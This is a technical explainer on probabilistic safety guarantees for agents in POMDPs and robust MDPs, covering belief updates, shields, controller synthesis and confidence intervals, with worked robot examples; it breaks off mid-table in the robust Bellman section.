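# Safety guarantees for learned agent policies under uncertainty about the environment model

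## What does a safety guarantee for an agent say?

A safety guarantee for an agent is a mathematical statement that puts an upper limit on the probability that the agent will cause a specified harm. The agent may be a delivery robot, an aircraft's collision-avoidance system or a program that recommends medical treatment. Each of these acts repeatedly, the results depend partly on chance, and every action changes what can happen next. Sequential decision theory, which studies such problems, developed in operations research in the 1950s. Control engineers, AI researchers and computer scientists who verify software now use its basic models.

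Every safety guarantee depends on an environment model, which describes how the agent's surroundings change and what its sensors register. These models come from measurement, expert judgement or training, and they can be wrong. The agent's policy, the rule for choosing its next action from its observations so far, increasingly comes from training too, usually through reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. A claim that a trained robot is "99% safe" therefore means little without specifying the harm, the model, and how inaccurate the model may be.

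### States, observations and beliefs

The basic model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward or cost for each step. The next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent always sees the current state. Suilen (2025) points out in *Robust and Reliable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* that for common objectives, such as reaching a target with the highest possible probability, the best policy needs no memory, only a table with one action per state. A fixed policy leaves no choices open, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a random process in which every event, such as the agent entering a bad state, has a definite probability.

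Real sensors rarely reveal the whole state. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, adds a set of observations and the probability O(o | s′, a) that the agent observes o after action a has led to s′. The agent does not see s′ itself. Suilen gives the example of a car in a small grid of streets that can sense only which directions are open. Several streets look identical, but the car has to drive south in one and north in another, so it must remember where it came from. In general, a POMDP policy takes the whole history of actions and observations as input.

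Histories grow with every step, but a probability distribution over the states can replace them. This distribution is the belief, b. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, the paper that brought POMDPs into mainstream AI, derive the rule for updating it. Suppose that the agent holds belief b, takes action a and observes o. Bayes' rule gives its new belief in a state s′:

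b′(s′) = Pr(o | s′, a, b) · Pr(s′ | a, b) / Pr(o | a, b)

The observation depends only on the action and the new state, so the first factor is O(o | s′, a). For the second factor, the agent adds up all the ways of arriving in s′, weighting each starting state by its old belief. The denominator is the same for every s′ and only scales the results so that they sum to one. This leaves

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

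In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot is somewhere in a corridor of four cells. The third cell is the goal, which the robot would recognise. The other three look alike, and the robot starts by giving each a probability of one third. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot in the opposite direction. After the robot moves east and does not see the goal, its probabilities for the first, second and fourth cells are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After it moves east again without seeing the goal, its probability for the fourth cell rises to 0.736.

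Given a belief computed in this way, no further detail of the history would improve the agent's prediction of the current state, so a policy can map beliefs to actions. This result holds when the agent computes the belief with the true T and O. If T or O is wrong, the formula still returns a probability distribution, and nothing in the output shows that it is wrong.

### A robot at a bridge

A delivery robot comes to a footbridge. One in five bridges of this type is rotten, so the robot's initial belief that this one is rotten is 0.2. It can look at the bridge with a sensor, cross it, or take a long detour. If the robot crosses, the bridge gives way if it is rotten and holds otherwise. The sensor reports "sound" with probability 0.9 if the bridge is sound and with probability 0.2 if it is rotten.

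Looking does not change the bridge, so the sum in the update reduces to the old belief. After one "sound" report the belief in rot is

0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.04 / 0.76 ≈ 5.3%

By the same calculation, a second "sound" report lowers the belief in rot from 5.3% to 1.2%. A "rotten" report raises the belief to 67% if it comes first, or to 31% if it follows a "sound" report. The robot crosses when its belief in rot is below 2%, so if it has time for two looks, it crosses only when both come back "sound" and otherwise takes the detour.

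| Policy | Belief in rot when crossing | Share of trips on which it crosses | Probability of a fall per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at once | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Cross after one "sound" report | 5.3% | 76% | 4% |
| Cross after two "sound" reports | 1.2% | 65.6% | 0.8% |
| Always take the detour | – | 0% | 0% |

The last column is lower than the first because the robot does not cross on every trip. In general, the probability of a fall is the average, over all trips, of the robot's belief in rot when it crosses, counting trips that end in a detour as zero. A robot that crosses only when its belief in rot is below 2% therefore falls on at most 2% of its trips, however many looks it takes. This is a small safety guarantee, and it depends on 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2 being the right numbers.

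### Three kinds of uncertainty

The robot does not know whether this particular bridge is rotten. This is uncertainty about the state, which the POMDP handles completely. The belief gives the probability that the bridge is rotten, and further observations reduce the uncertainty.

The engineers who built the robot may also be unsure of the numbers in the model. Suppose the sensor reports "sound" on 30% of rotten bridges, but the figure in the model is 20%. After two "sound" reports, the robot computes a 1.2% probability that the bridge is rotten and crosses. The correct probability is 2.7%, which is above the robot's own threshold. Looking at the same bridge again would not reveal the error, so someone has to test the sensor on other bridges whose condition is known.

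*Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, two terms common in engineering. Aleatoric uncertainty belongs to the process, as with measurement noise, and probabilities describe it well. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. Doubt about a transition probability mixes the two, because it is a lack of knowledge about a chance process. A single best estimate of the probability hides that doubt. Suilen gives the example of a coin that lands heads once in two flips, or 500 times in 1,000. The estimate is one half in both cases, but the second deserves far more trust.

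Researchers disagree about whether to put a probability distribution on the unknown numbers as well. Bayesian methods do. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) also treats the transition probabilities as random variables, and it scores each policy by a risk measure, a function that can give extra weight to bad outcomes. Badings and colleagues object that such a distribution often has no basis. If we know only that a car's mass lies between 950 and 1,050 kg, nothing justifies calling one value more likely than another. They would plan for the worst case over the whole interval.

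Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example, retold by Formenti (2026) in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, is a classic argument from decision theory on the same side. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A sensible person may prefer betting on red to betting on black, and also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both choices, since the first requires it to be below one third and the second above. This person treats an unknown probability differently from a known one, which Formenti defends as reasonable when the stakes are high. Using the set also has a practical advantage for safety work, because the resulting guarantee does not depend on anyone's prior. The drawback is caution, since the worst case may be very unlikely.

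Both approaches assume that the true model is among those under consideration, which is called realizability. Suppose someone has painted over the rot, so that every look at this bridge returns "sound". The bridge model treats the sensor's errors as independent from one look to the next, so no choice of error rates can represent the paint. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, distinguish this case, misspecification, from uncertainty over a list of models that contains the true one. Formenti, following earlier work by Hansen and Marinacci, uses three terms. "Risk" is the uncertainty that remains when a single probability model is given, which would include uncertainty about the hidden state of the bridge. "Ambiguity" is doubt about which model in a set is correct, and "misspecification" is the possibility that none is. He adds that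 a decision maker facing ambiguity expects that enough of the right evidence would settle on one of the models in the set, while one facing misspecification does not.

### What counts as a violation

A guarantee also needs a safety specification, the formal statement of what must not happen. The literature has many. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven, and three types matter most here:

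- The agent never enters a bad state; the probability of doing so is zero.
- The agent enters a bad state with probability at most p over a stated period.
- The expected total cost of the agent's behaviour stays below a limit.

Under a strict "never" requirement, the robot at the bridge must take the detour. A rotten bridge produces a "sound" report one time in five, so no number of good reports can reduce the robot's belief that the bridge is rotten to zero. Wachi and colleagues observe that requirements that must hold with probability one usually give more safety and less reward, and here the robot gains safety by giving up the bridge altogether.

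A limit on the probability of falling allows the robot to cross, but its meaning depends on the period it covers. The robot that waits for two "sound" reports falls on 0.8% of trips. Over 100 trips to different bridges, with the robot replaced after each fall, the chance of at least one fall is 55%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) includes the period in its definition, which requires the agent to stay in the safe set at every step from 0 to T with at least a chosen probability.

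A limit on expected cost is the most common choice in reinforcement learning, because a cost has the same mathematical structure as a reward and the same algorithms can handle it. It is also the easiest to misread. Suppose a fall destroys a $100,000 robot and the operator limits the expected loss to $5,000 per trip. Crossing after a single "sound" report leads to a fall on 4% of trips, so the expected loss is $4,000 and the crossing is allowed. A 2% limit on the probability of a fall would forbid it.

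The operator could fix this by lowering the limit to $2,000, because a robot can fall only once per trip and so expected cost rises with the probability of a fall. When harm can last for several steps, no limit on the average amount of harm is equivalent to a limit on its probability. Suppose that on a long wooden walkway, a robot following one policy gets stuck on rotten planks for ten steps on 1% of trips, and under a second policy it spends a single step on them on 10% of trips. Both policies average 0.1 unsafe steps per trip, so any limit on that average permits both or neither. A 2% limit on the probability of touching a rotten plank permits the first and forbids the second.

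Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of ever entering a bad state is at most the expected number of steps spent in bad states. Keeping that number below 0.02 therefore keeps the probability below 2%, though it is stricter than necessary. This doesn't hold for the many algorithms that discount later steps, because the proof counts every step in full. With a discount factor of 0.95, an unsafe step at time 50 counts for about 0.077, so a policy could enter a bad state then with probability 0.26 and still meet a discounted limit of 0.02.

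A limit on average damage can also allow wide variation between episodes. The experiments in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) use a tiny MDP in which going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, while going right ends the episode. If damage must never exceed five units, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If damage must average at most c, the optimal policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c) at each step. For c = 5, damage then exceeds five units in about a third of episodes.

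### The general form of a guarantee

Most of the guarantees in this field fit one pattern. Let π be the policy, U a set of environment models (the uncertainty set), and M* the true environment. Then:

- for every model M in U, the probability that π violates the specification in M is at most p;
- with confidence at least 1 − δ, the set U contains M*.

Together these imply, with confidence 1 − δ, that the probability of a violation in the real environment is at most p. Suilen states the same idea for performance, that if the real environment is in the set, the policy does at least as well there as in the worst member of the set. A policy evaluated or optimised against that worst member is called robust.

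In the bridge example, let U contain every model in which the sensor reports "sound" on a rotten bridge with some probability q between 0.1 and 0.3. The robot that waits for two "sound" reports falls with probability 0.2 × q², which is between 0.2% and 1.8%, so it meets a limit of 2% per trip under every model in U. If the engineers are less sure of their sensor and extend the range to 0.4, the worst case rises to 3.2% and the guarantee no longer holds. Enlarging U makes it more likely to include the true model, but it also makes the limit harder to meet under every model in the set.

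The numbers p and δ measure different things. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes both in the requirement, with one bound for the probability of a violation and another for confidence. The number p describes chance in the world, which is drawn afresh on each trip, while δ describes the data from which engineers built the set U. If that data was unrepresentative, U misses the true environment, and every robot in the fleet runs with the same flaw on every trip. Over the whole process of gathering data, building the set and sending a robot out once, the probability of a fall is at most p + δ. With δ at 5%, cutting p from 1% to 0.1% lowers this bound only from 6% to 5.1%.

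The confidence level 1 − δ also depends on assumptions. The standard ways of building U from data require a known list of states and independent samples from an environment that does not change. If these assumptions fail, the confidence level no longer applies to the real environment, so it does not protect against misspecification.

### Where learning enters

Kaelbling and colleagues divide a POMDP agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which turns the belief into an action. Training can produce either component or the environment model that both depend on, and each choice affects a different part of the guarantee.

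In principle, π can be a learned policy as well as a hand-written one, because the general form of the guarantee doesn't depend on how π was produced. The difficulty is calculating the learned policy's probability of violation. If the policy's memory is a finite set of nodes (a finite-state controller), Suilen's construction pairs each node with each state of the environment. This produces an ordinary Markov chain, for which the probability can be calculated exactly, but there is no similar shortcut for large neural networks.

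An alternative is to estimate the probability by running the policy many times. Mestres and colleagues do this during training, for agents that see the state. They prove that, with high probability, the policy stays within a small margin of its safety limit through K successive updates. The margin shrinks as the number of runs per update grows, down to a floor set by the bias of the estimates. Estimating a collision probability to within 0.01, with a failure chance of 0.001 per update, requires roughly 166,000 runs per update under their formula, and a further condition grows with the number of parameters in the policy. They acknowledge that their robot experiments do not meet all the assumptions of the theorem. The bound also applies only to the environment that produced the runs. If a policy is trained in simulation, as theirs were before they ran on a humanoid robot and a small drone,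 the bound covers its behavior in the simulator.

When the model is learned, training gives estimates of T and O, and the engineer has to choose a set U around them wide enough to contain the true T and O with the confidence specified by δ. More data allows a narrower U. For example, 1,000 coin flips justify a narrower range for the coin's bias than two flips do, even when both give the same estimate.

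Learned perception affects O and, through it, every belief. If a camera and a neural network that labels pictures "sound" or "rotten" replace the bridge sensor, 0.9 and 0.2 become the network's hit rate and error rate on test pictures. If wet wood then doubles the error rate, the policy receives wrong beliefs, even though the policy itself is unchanged and may be safe when its beliefs are correct. Some systems train a single recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step, to act as both estimator and policy. Such an agent has no explicit belief to check against a threshold like 2%, so a guarantee has to cover the whole process from observations to action.

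## Can safety be guaranteed when the model is right but the state is hidden?

Even if every probability in a POMDP is correct and the hidden state is the only thing the agent does not know, no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP and every limit, whether some policy keeps the probability of ever causing harm below that limit, such as 1%. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that it is undecidable whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. For MDPs, algorithms can determine whether a policy meets the harm limit in polynomial time.

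Their proof adapts an older result about probabilistic finite automata, machines that read a string of symbols and change state at random with each one. A POMDP whose observations carry no information behaves the same way. The agent learns nothing as it goes, so a policy amounts to a fixed string of actions, and a good policy exists only if a good string does. There is no limit on how long that string may have to be, and the agent can pass through infinitely many different beliefs along the way. If the number of steps is fixed, a program can in principle solve the problem by trying every way of responding to the finitely many possible histories.

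The engineer can also set a stricter requirement, that the policy avoid the bad states with probability one. Deciding whether such a policy exists is EXPTIME-complete, so an algorithm can always answer this, but any such algorithm needs time exponential in the size of the POMDP in the worst case. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) shows that such a policy may need memory exponential in the number of states, but never more.

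### Why only the support matters

A policy breaks a "never" requirement if at least one path to a bad state has positive probability. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so it is positive whenever every step is possible, whether the steps have probability 0.9 or 0.000001. The agent can therefore forget how likely each state is and keep track only of which states are possible. This set is the belief support, B. After action a and observation o, the new support is

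B′ = { s′ : T(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(o | s′, a) > 0 }

This is the belief update without the probabilities. In the corridor example of Kaelbling and colleagues, the robot's probabilities changed with each move, but the support remained the first, second and fourth cells. *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (2011) notes that, for safety, succeeding with probability one is equivalent to succeeding on every possible run.

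A POMDP with n states has infinitely many beliefs but only 2ⁿ − 1 supports, so a program can examine every support. Suppose a robot stands on a loading platform with six positions in a row. Position 6 is over the edge, and position 5 slopes so steeply that a robot there slides over the edge whatever it does. Moving east takes the robot one or two positions. Moving west takes it one position, or leaves it in place if it is at position 1. The robot has no other actions and no useful sensor, and it starts at position 1 or 2.

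Of the 63 supports, the program first deletes the 32 that contain position 6. It then deletes any support from which every action could lead to a deleted one, which removes the 16 remaining supports that contain position 5. That leaves the 15 non-empty subsets of {1, 2, 3, 4}. From any of these, the robot can move west and its support will still be one of the 15, so the deletions stop. These 15 supports form the winning region, and the robot can stay safe forever exactly when its support is one of them. The result is the same whether an eastward move covers two positions half the time or once in a thousand moves.

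### Almost perfect safety

A safety objective in a POMDP has value 1 if policies can achieve it with probabilities arbitrarily close to one. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024), in *Revelations*, prove that some policy then achieves it with probability exactly one.

The proof assumes the opposite, that every policy has some chance of reaching a bad state. It replaces chance with an opponent who picks, at every step, any outcome that has positive probability. Under the assumption, this opponent can always drive the agent into a bad state without passing through the same support twice, so the path takes at most 2ⁿ − 1 steps. If β is the smallest positive probability in the model, the path has probability at least β raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1. Every policy therefore fails with at least this fixed positive probability, so the probability of success can't approach one.

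With six states and β = 0.1, the number is 10⁻⁶³. An engineer who knows only that no perfectly safe policy exists therefore has almost no information about whether a failure rate of one in a billion is achievable.

Reaching a target is different, because a policy can sometimes make success as likely as desired but not certain. Suppose a robot must push a cart into a lift but cannot see whether the lift has arrived (an example adapted from Belly and colleagues). Each second, the lift arrives with probability one half if it is not already there. A cart pushed too early falls down the shaft. A robot that waits n seconds before pushing delivers the cart with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. This approaches one as n grows, but no policy delivers the cart with certainty. If the only requirement is that the cart must not fall, the robot can guarantee this by never pushing.

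The same difference appears in the complexity results, which *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) sets out for a wide range of objectives:

| Required probability | Avoiding bad states | Reaching a target |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| As close to one as desired | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |
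| Above a given threshold | Undecidable | Undecidable |

Exact probabilities also do not affect whether a policy can reach a target with probability one. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015) adds that if the policy may use only the latest observation, the problem's complexity drops to NP-complete. Such problems are still hard in theory, but satisfiability solvers can often solve them in practice.

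### How a shield works

The computation described so far searches for a safe policy. A shield uses the same computation to make a policy produced by another method safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) combines shields for POMDPs with deep reinforcement learning.

Before the agent runs, a program computes the winning region. For each support in the region, it lists the actions that keep the support in the region whatever the agent observes next. On the platform, moving west is listed for all 15 supports, and moving east only for {1}, {2} and {1, 2}. While the agent runs, a state estimator updates the support after each action and observation, and the shield blocks every action not listed for the current support. The policy chooses among the rest. If the policy is a neural network, the software sets the probability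 of each blocked action to zero before selecting an action.

The robot on the platform starts with support {1, 2}, so the shield allows it to move east, after which it could be at position 2, 3 or 4. Another move east could take it to 5 or 6, so the shield blocks that action until the robot has moved west twice and its support is {1, 2} again.

The proof is a short induction. The support starts in the winning region, and every permitted action keeps it there. No support in the region contains a bad state, and the true state always lies in the support, so the agent never enters a bad state. The proof doesn't depend on how the policy chooses among the permitted actions. The guarantee therefore holds throughout training, from an untrained network that acts at random to the final policy, and it would hold even for a policy trained to cause harm. Without this protection, an agent that learns by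 trial and error has to enter a bad state before it can learn to avoid it.

In the general form of a guarantee, p is zero here, and U contains every environment whose possible transitions all appear in the model, whatever their probabilities. The model may include transitions that never occur, which only makes the shield more cautious, but it must include every transition that can. It must also be right about which observations each state can produce.

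Avoiding bad states is rarely enough, because an agent can do that by standing still or by entering a dead end from which it can never finish its task. Carr and colleagues therefore use shields that also keep the target reachable with probability one. These shields require the model's transitions to match the real environment's exactly, since a transition that exists only in the model might provide the only route to the target. A policy that keeps trying every permitted action will then reach the target eventually, though the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes.

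### Shields in experiments

Carr and colleagues tested shields on six grid tasks, with models of a few hundred to a few thousand states. In one, an agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing where it started or exactly how far each move will take it, and it observes only whether its current cell is a trap or the exit. In another it has to reach a door while evading a faster robot that it can see only at close range. The main learner was REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that adjusts a neural network after each complete episode. An episode can contain at most one violation. These are the violation counts across 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six tasks:

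| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield, then sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield, then gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

The shielded agent's zero violations follow from the theorem, because the shield's model had the same transitions as the simulator. In the experiments, an agent trained without a shield still broke the rule often after training. Giving the agent the support as an extra input, without blocking any actions, sped up learning but did not make it safe.

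Shielded agents also tended to learn faster. These tasks give almost no reward until the agent reaches its goal, so an agent that crashes early never discovers the reward there. In the maze of traps, an unshielded random agent crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded random agent, which cannot crash, reached the exit after about 47. In a task with patrolling robots, the unshielded learner settled in a corner that the patrols could not reach and never moved towards the goal.

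The last two rows of the table concern an agent that trains with a shield and then loses it. If the shield is removed suddenly, the agent has no experience of the blocked actions and has to learn about them by making mistakes. When the experimenters applied the shield with a probability that fell slowly from one to zero, the agent learned to avoid most of those actions itself. Five violations are far fewer than 1,023, but the agent no longer has a safety guarantee, and the evidence for its safety comes from testing one trained network in one simulator.

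### Splitting the shield into parts

The number of supports doubles with every additional state, which limits this method to small models. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide the model into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and compute a shield for each. Each part also includes the states just outside its boundary that the agent could enter in one step, and treats them as end points. At run time, each shield tracks which states in its part are possible, and the agent may take only the actions that all the shields permit. The combined shield never permits a step into a bad state, because every state the agent could enter next belongs to at least one part, and that part's shield blocks the action if the state is bad.

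The theorem does not show that a permitted action always exists. Suppose an engineer divides the platform between positions 4 and 5. In the western part, position 5 is an end point but not a bad state, so the western shield lets a robot at position 3 move east. If the robot lands on 5, the eastern shield has no safe action, and the robot slides over the edge. An engineer who uses the basic construction has to choose boundaries that prevent this, or mark such positions as bad in advance.

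The following times are for some of the larger tasks. The researchers stopped any computation that took longer than 100,000 seconds, about 28 hours.

| Task | States in full model | Time for one shield | Time for shield in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze of traps, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Maze of traps, 20 × 20 | 401 | stopped | 1,605 s |
| Evading a robot, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
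| Intercepting a robot, 10 × 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| Intercepting a robot, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | stopped | 4,601 s |

The paper claims that the environments a shield can cover are two orders of magnitude larger than before, but its own figures support only about a fivefold increase. The largest model that the single-shield method handled had 10,368 states, and the largest with a stated size that the new method handled had 49,235. The number of states is also a poor guide to difficulty. The maze with 257 states took four times as long as the evasion task with 10,368, probably because the agent in the maze observes so little that its supports stay large.

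Agents with divided shields committed no violations either. They reached their goal in 75% of training runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield and 25% for agents with none. After training, both kinds of shielded agent succeeded 95% of the time. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu chose the divisions by hand for each task, and they suggest that software could look for weakly connected regions of the transition graph instead.

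### Thresholds below one

Many systems cannot meet a "never" requirement, so their designers have to accept a small probability of harm. Supports don't help to calculate that probability. In an example based on one from Chatterjee and colleagues, an agent with no choices moves from its starting state to one of two states that look alike, each with probability one half. In one it is safe forever, and from the other it eventually enters a bad state, so it stays safe with probability one half. But the support contains both states, and a bad state is always possible on the next step, so a calculation that treats supports as ordinary states gives a probability of harm of one.

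A program that handles thresholds therefore needs the probabilities, and it cannot succeed on every input because the problem is undecidable. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) shows that if any policy stays safe with probability above a threshold α, then some finite-state controller does too, so a program can still search for such a controller.

The argument builds on the gap below perfect safety. Let W be the set of beliefs from which some policy is safe with probability one. Outside W, every policy has at least a fixed chance of failing within a fixed number of steps, so an agent that never enters W will eventually fail. If a policy is safe with probability above α, there is therefore a finite number of steps d by which it has entered W with probability above α. A controller can copy the policy for d steps and then switch to a perfectly safe one,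 and both parts need only finite memory. A program that tries every finite-state controller in turn will therefore find one that is safe with probability above α if one exists, and will otherwise run forever.

Trying every possible controller is too slow, so Chakraborty and colleagues combine three existing tools in a method called CPLUS. A planner called DESPOT chooses an action for any given history by simulating a sample of possible futures. L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning finite automata from queries, queries the planner for its actions after various histories. It merges histories that appear to require the same future behaviour into a single node, which produces a candidate controller. Storm, a probabilistic model checker, then calculates the controller's probability of staying safe in the POMDP. If this exceeds α, the search ends. Otherwise, Storm returns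 a set of unsafe paths whose total probability is too high, CPLUS finds a point on one of them where the controller's action differs from the planner's, and L* uses it to refine the controller.

In their example, a robot on a grid four cells wide sees only the colour of its cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot in place. The robot must stay on the grid and avoid certain cells with probability above 0.7. The first candidate controller has a single node and always moves right. Storm finds that four successful moves, which have probability 0.66, take the robot off the grid. The planner would have turned at the fourth step. With that correction, L* produces a controller with four nodes that moves right three times and then goes up and down between two safe cells. All three moves to the right succeed with probability 0.729, above the required 0.7.

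The guarantee comes entirely from Storm's calculation, so the planner does not have to be reliable. The planner, DESPOT, maximises a discounted reward, which gives late harm too little weight, but Storm counts harm in full whenever it occurs. Poor planner output can only make the search fail or continue indefinitely. The method is certain to finish if the planner's policy is equivalent to some finite-state controller and exceeds the threshold by a margin.

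The experiments compared CPLUS with PAYNT, which searches through controllers of increasing size, and with Storm's planner, which explores beliefs one by one up to a limit. PAYNT is very fast when a tiny controller suffices. On random 20 × 20 grids with a threshold of 0.5, it solved four of five instances in about a hundredth of a second each, while CPLUS solved none. PAYNT does worse when the task requires memory. In one task the robot has to go right 50 times and then down, and CPLUS found a controller with 53 nodes in 139 seconds, while PAYNT found nothing in ten minutes. Storm's planner solved that task in a second, but on the random grids it explored millions of beliefs without finding a policy of any value.

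Whenever CPLUS met the threshold on these benchmarks, PAYNT or Storm also met it, and faster. But CPLUS handled both kinds of task, and its controllers are compact. For a card-guessing game in which Storm's planner explored 919 beliefs, CPLUS turned the resulting policy into a verified controller with 47 nodes. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend running CPLUS alongside the other tools. None of the models in their main comparison has more than about 400 states, and L* slows down when there are many observations. Most of the thresholds were between 0.2 and 0.8, far below what a safety engineer would accept.

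### What the guarantees cost

CPLUS requires every probability in the model to be correct. A shield requires only the transition graph, which lists the states that can follow each state, but an error there is just as serious. Suppose a wet floor lets the robot on the platform slide three positions in one move, and this slide is missing from the graph. A step east from position 2 can then take the robot to position 5, and the shield permits that step. An engineer can add doubtful transitions to the graph, but each one enlarges the supports and blocks more actions.

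Adding every conceivable transition to the model may leave no actions for a shield to permit. Suppose a wheel fault on the platform turns one westward move in a million into an eastward one. A robot at position 4 now has no safe action, so the program deletes every support that contains position 4. It then deletes those that contain position 3, for the same reason, and continues until the winning region is empty. No policy meets the requirement and no shield exists, even though the robot could have worked for years with little risk.

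A shield would likewise never let the robot at the bridge cross, because "rotten" never leaves the support of the robot's belief. Carr and colleagues saw a milder form of this in the evasion task, where the shield blocked moves that had only a very low probability of causing a collision. Unshielded agents that made those moves rarely came to harm and earned about as much reward as shielded ones. A shield has to use probabilities to permit such moves while limiting the risk. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates these probabilities from sampled transitions.

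## What can be guaranteed when the model's probabilities are estimated from data?

Engineers usually estimate a model's probabilities by trying an action many times in the same state, or testing a sensor on many objects whose condition they know, and recording how often each result occurs. The observed share is a point estimate of the probability, and it is almost never exactly right. Engineers therefore usually replace each estimate with an interval that contains the true probability with a stated confidence. The uncertainty set then consists of every model whose probabilities fit the intervals.

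### From counts to intervals

Suppose the engineers in the bridge example test their sensor on 20 bridges that they know are rotten, and it reports "sound" on five of them. The point estimate of the false "sound" rate is 25%. Using the Clopper-Pearson interval (1934), the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is between about 9% and 49%. The lower end is the rate at which five or more false reports would occur with probability 2.5%, and the upper end is the rate at which five or fewer would occur with that probability.

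In general, suppose a result occurs k times in n independent trials, and the engineers accept a probability τ that the interval misses the true value. The ends of the interval are

lower = Beta⁻¹(τ/2; k, n − k + 1)

upper = Beta⁻¹(1 − τ/2; k + 1, n − k)

where Beta⁻¹(x; a, b) is the point below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has probability x. If k is zero the lower end is 0, and if k equals n the upper end is 1.

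Clopper-Pearson limits are valid for every sample size. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses them instead of the narrower Wilson interval, which can miss the true value more often than its stated rate when samples are few or the probability is close to 0 or 1. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler but gives wider intervals. For a result that never occurs in 1,000 trials, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 4.3% with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.37% with Clopper-Pearson.

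A model contains many probabilities, and the guarantee requires all their intervals to be correct at once. If there are ψ intervals and each misses its true value with probability at most τ, then by the union bound the probability that at least one misses is at most ψτ, however the errors are correlated. In the general form of a guarantee, δ is then ψτ. For 95% joint confidence in a model with 1,000 transitions, τ must be 0.00005. With large samples, this makes each interval only about twice as wide as an ordinary 95% interval.

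### The bridge with an uncertain sensor

The other two numbers in the bridge model, the share of rotten bridges and the rate of correct "sound" reports, need intervals too, but the example keeps them at 0.2 and 0.9. If the false "sound" rate may be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, the worst case for the robot is 0.5. After two "sound" reports the probability of rot is then

0.2 × 0.5² / (0.2 × 0.5² + 0.8 × 0.9²) = 0.05 / 0.698 ≈ 7.2%

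The original model gave 1.2%.

| "Sound" reports required | Worst-case belief in rot when crossing | Worst-case probability of a fall per trip | Share of sound bridges crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2% | 5% | 81% |
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.5% | 73% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 1.25% | 66% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 0.6% | 59% |

The robot crosses only when its belief that a bridge is rotten is below 2%, so it now needs five "sound" reports. (Four would be enough if the operator instead limited the probability of a fall per trip to 2%.) With this extra caution, the robot turns away from 41% of sound bridges, up from 19%.

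More testing would reduce the number of extra reports the robot needs. If the sensor reported "sound" on 20 of 100 rotten bridges, the upper limit would fall to 0.29 and three reports would be enough. With 200 false reports in 1,000 tests, the limit would be 0.23, and the robot could go back to two.

### A game against the worst case

The same idea extends from one sensor to a whole MDP. For each state s and action a, let P(s, a) be the set of all distributions over next states whose probabilities lie within the intervals. An MDP with such sets in place of exact probabilities is called a robust MDP. To find the lowest probability of harm that a policy can guarantee, a program solves a game in which the agent picks an action and an imaginary adversary then picks the distribution in P(s, a) that is worst for the agent.

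Let V(s) be an estimate of the worst-case probability of harm from state s. The robust Bellman operator B, which updates this estimate, is

(BV)(s) = 1 if s is a bad state, and otherwise min over a of [ max over μ in P(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) V(s′) ]

Suppose a robot can take a shortcut along a ledge. It may fall at once, stop near the edge or reach the far side. The worst-case probability of a later fall is 10% from near the edge and zero from the far side.

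| Outcome | Interval | Harm from there, V | Adversary's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls at once | 1–3% | 100% | 3% |
| Stops near the edge | 10–30% | 10% | 27% |
| Reaches the far side | 70–85% | 0% | 70% |

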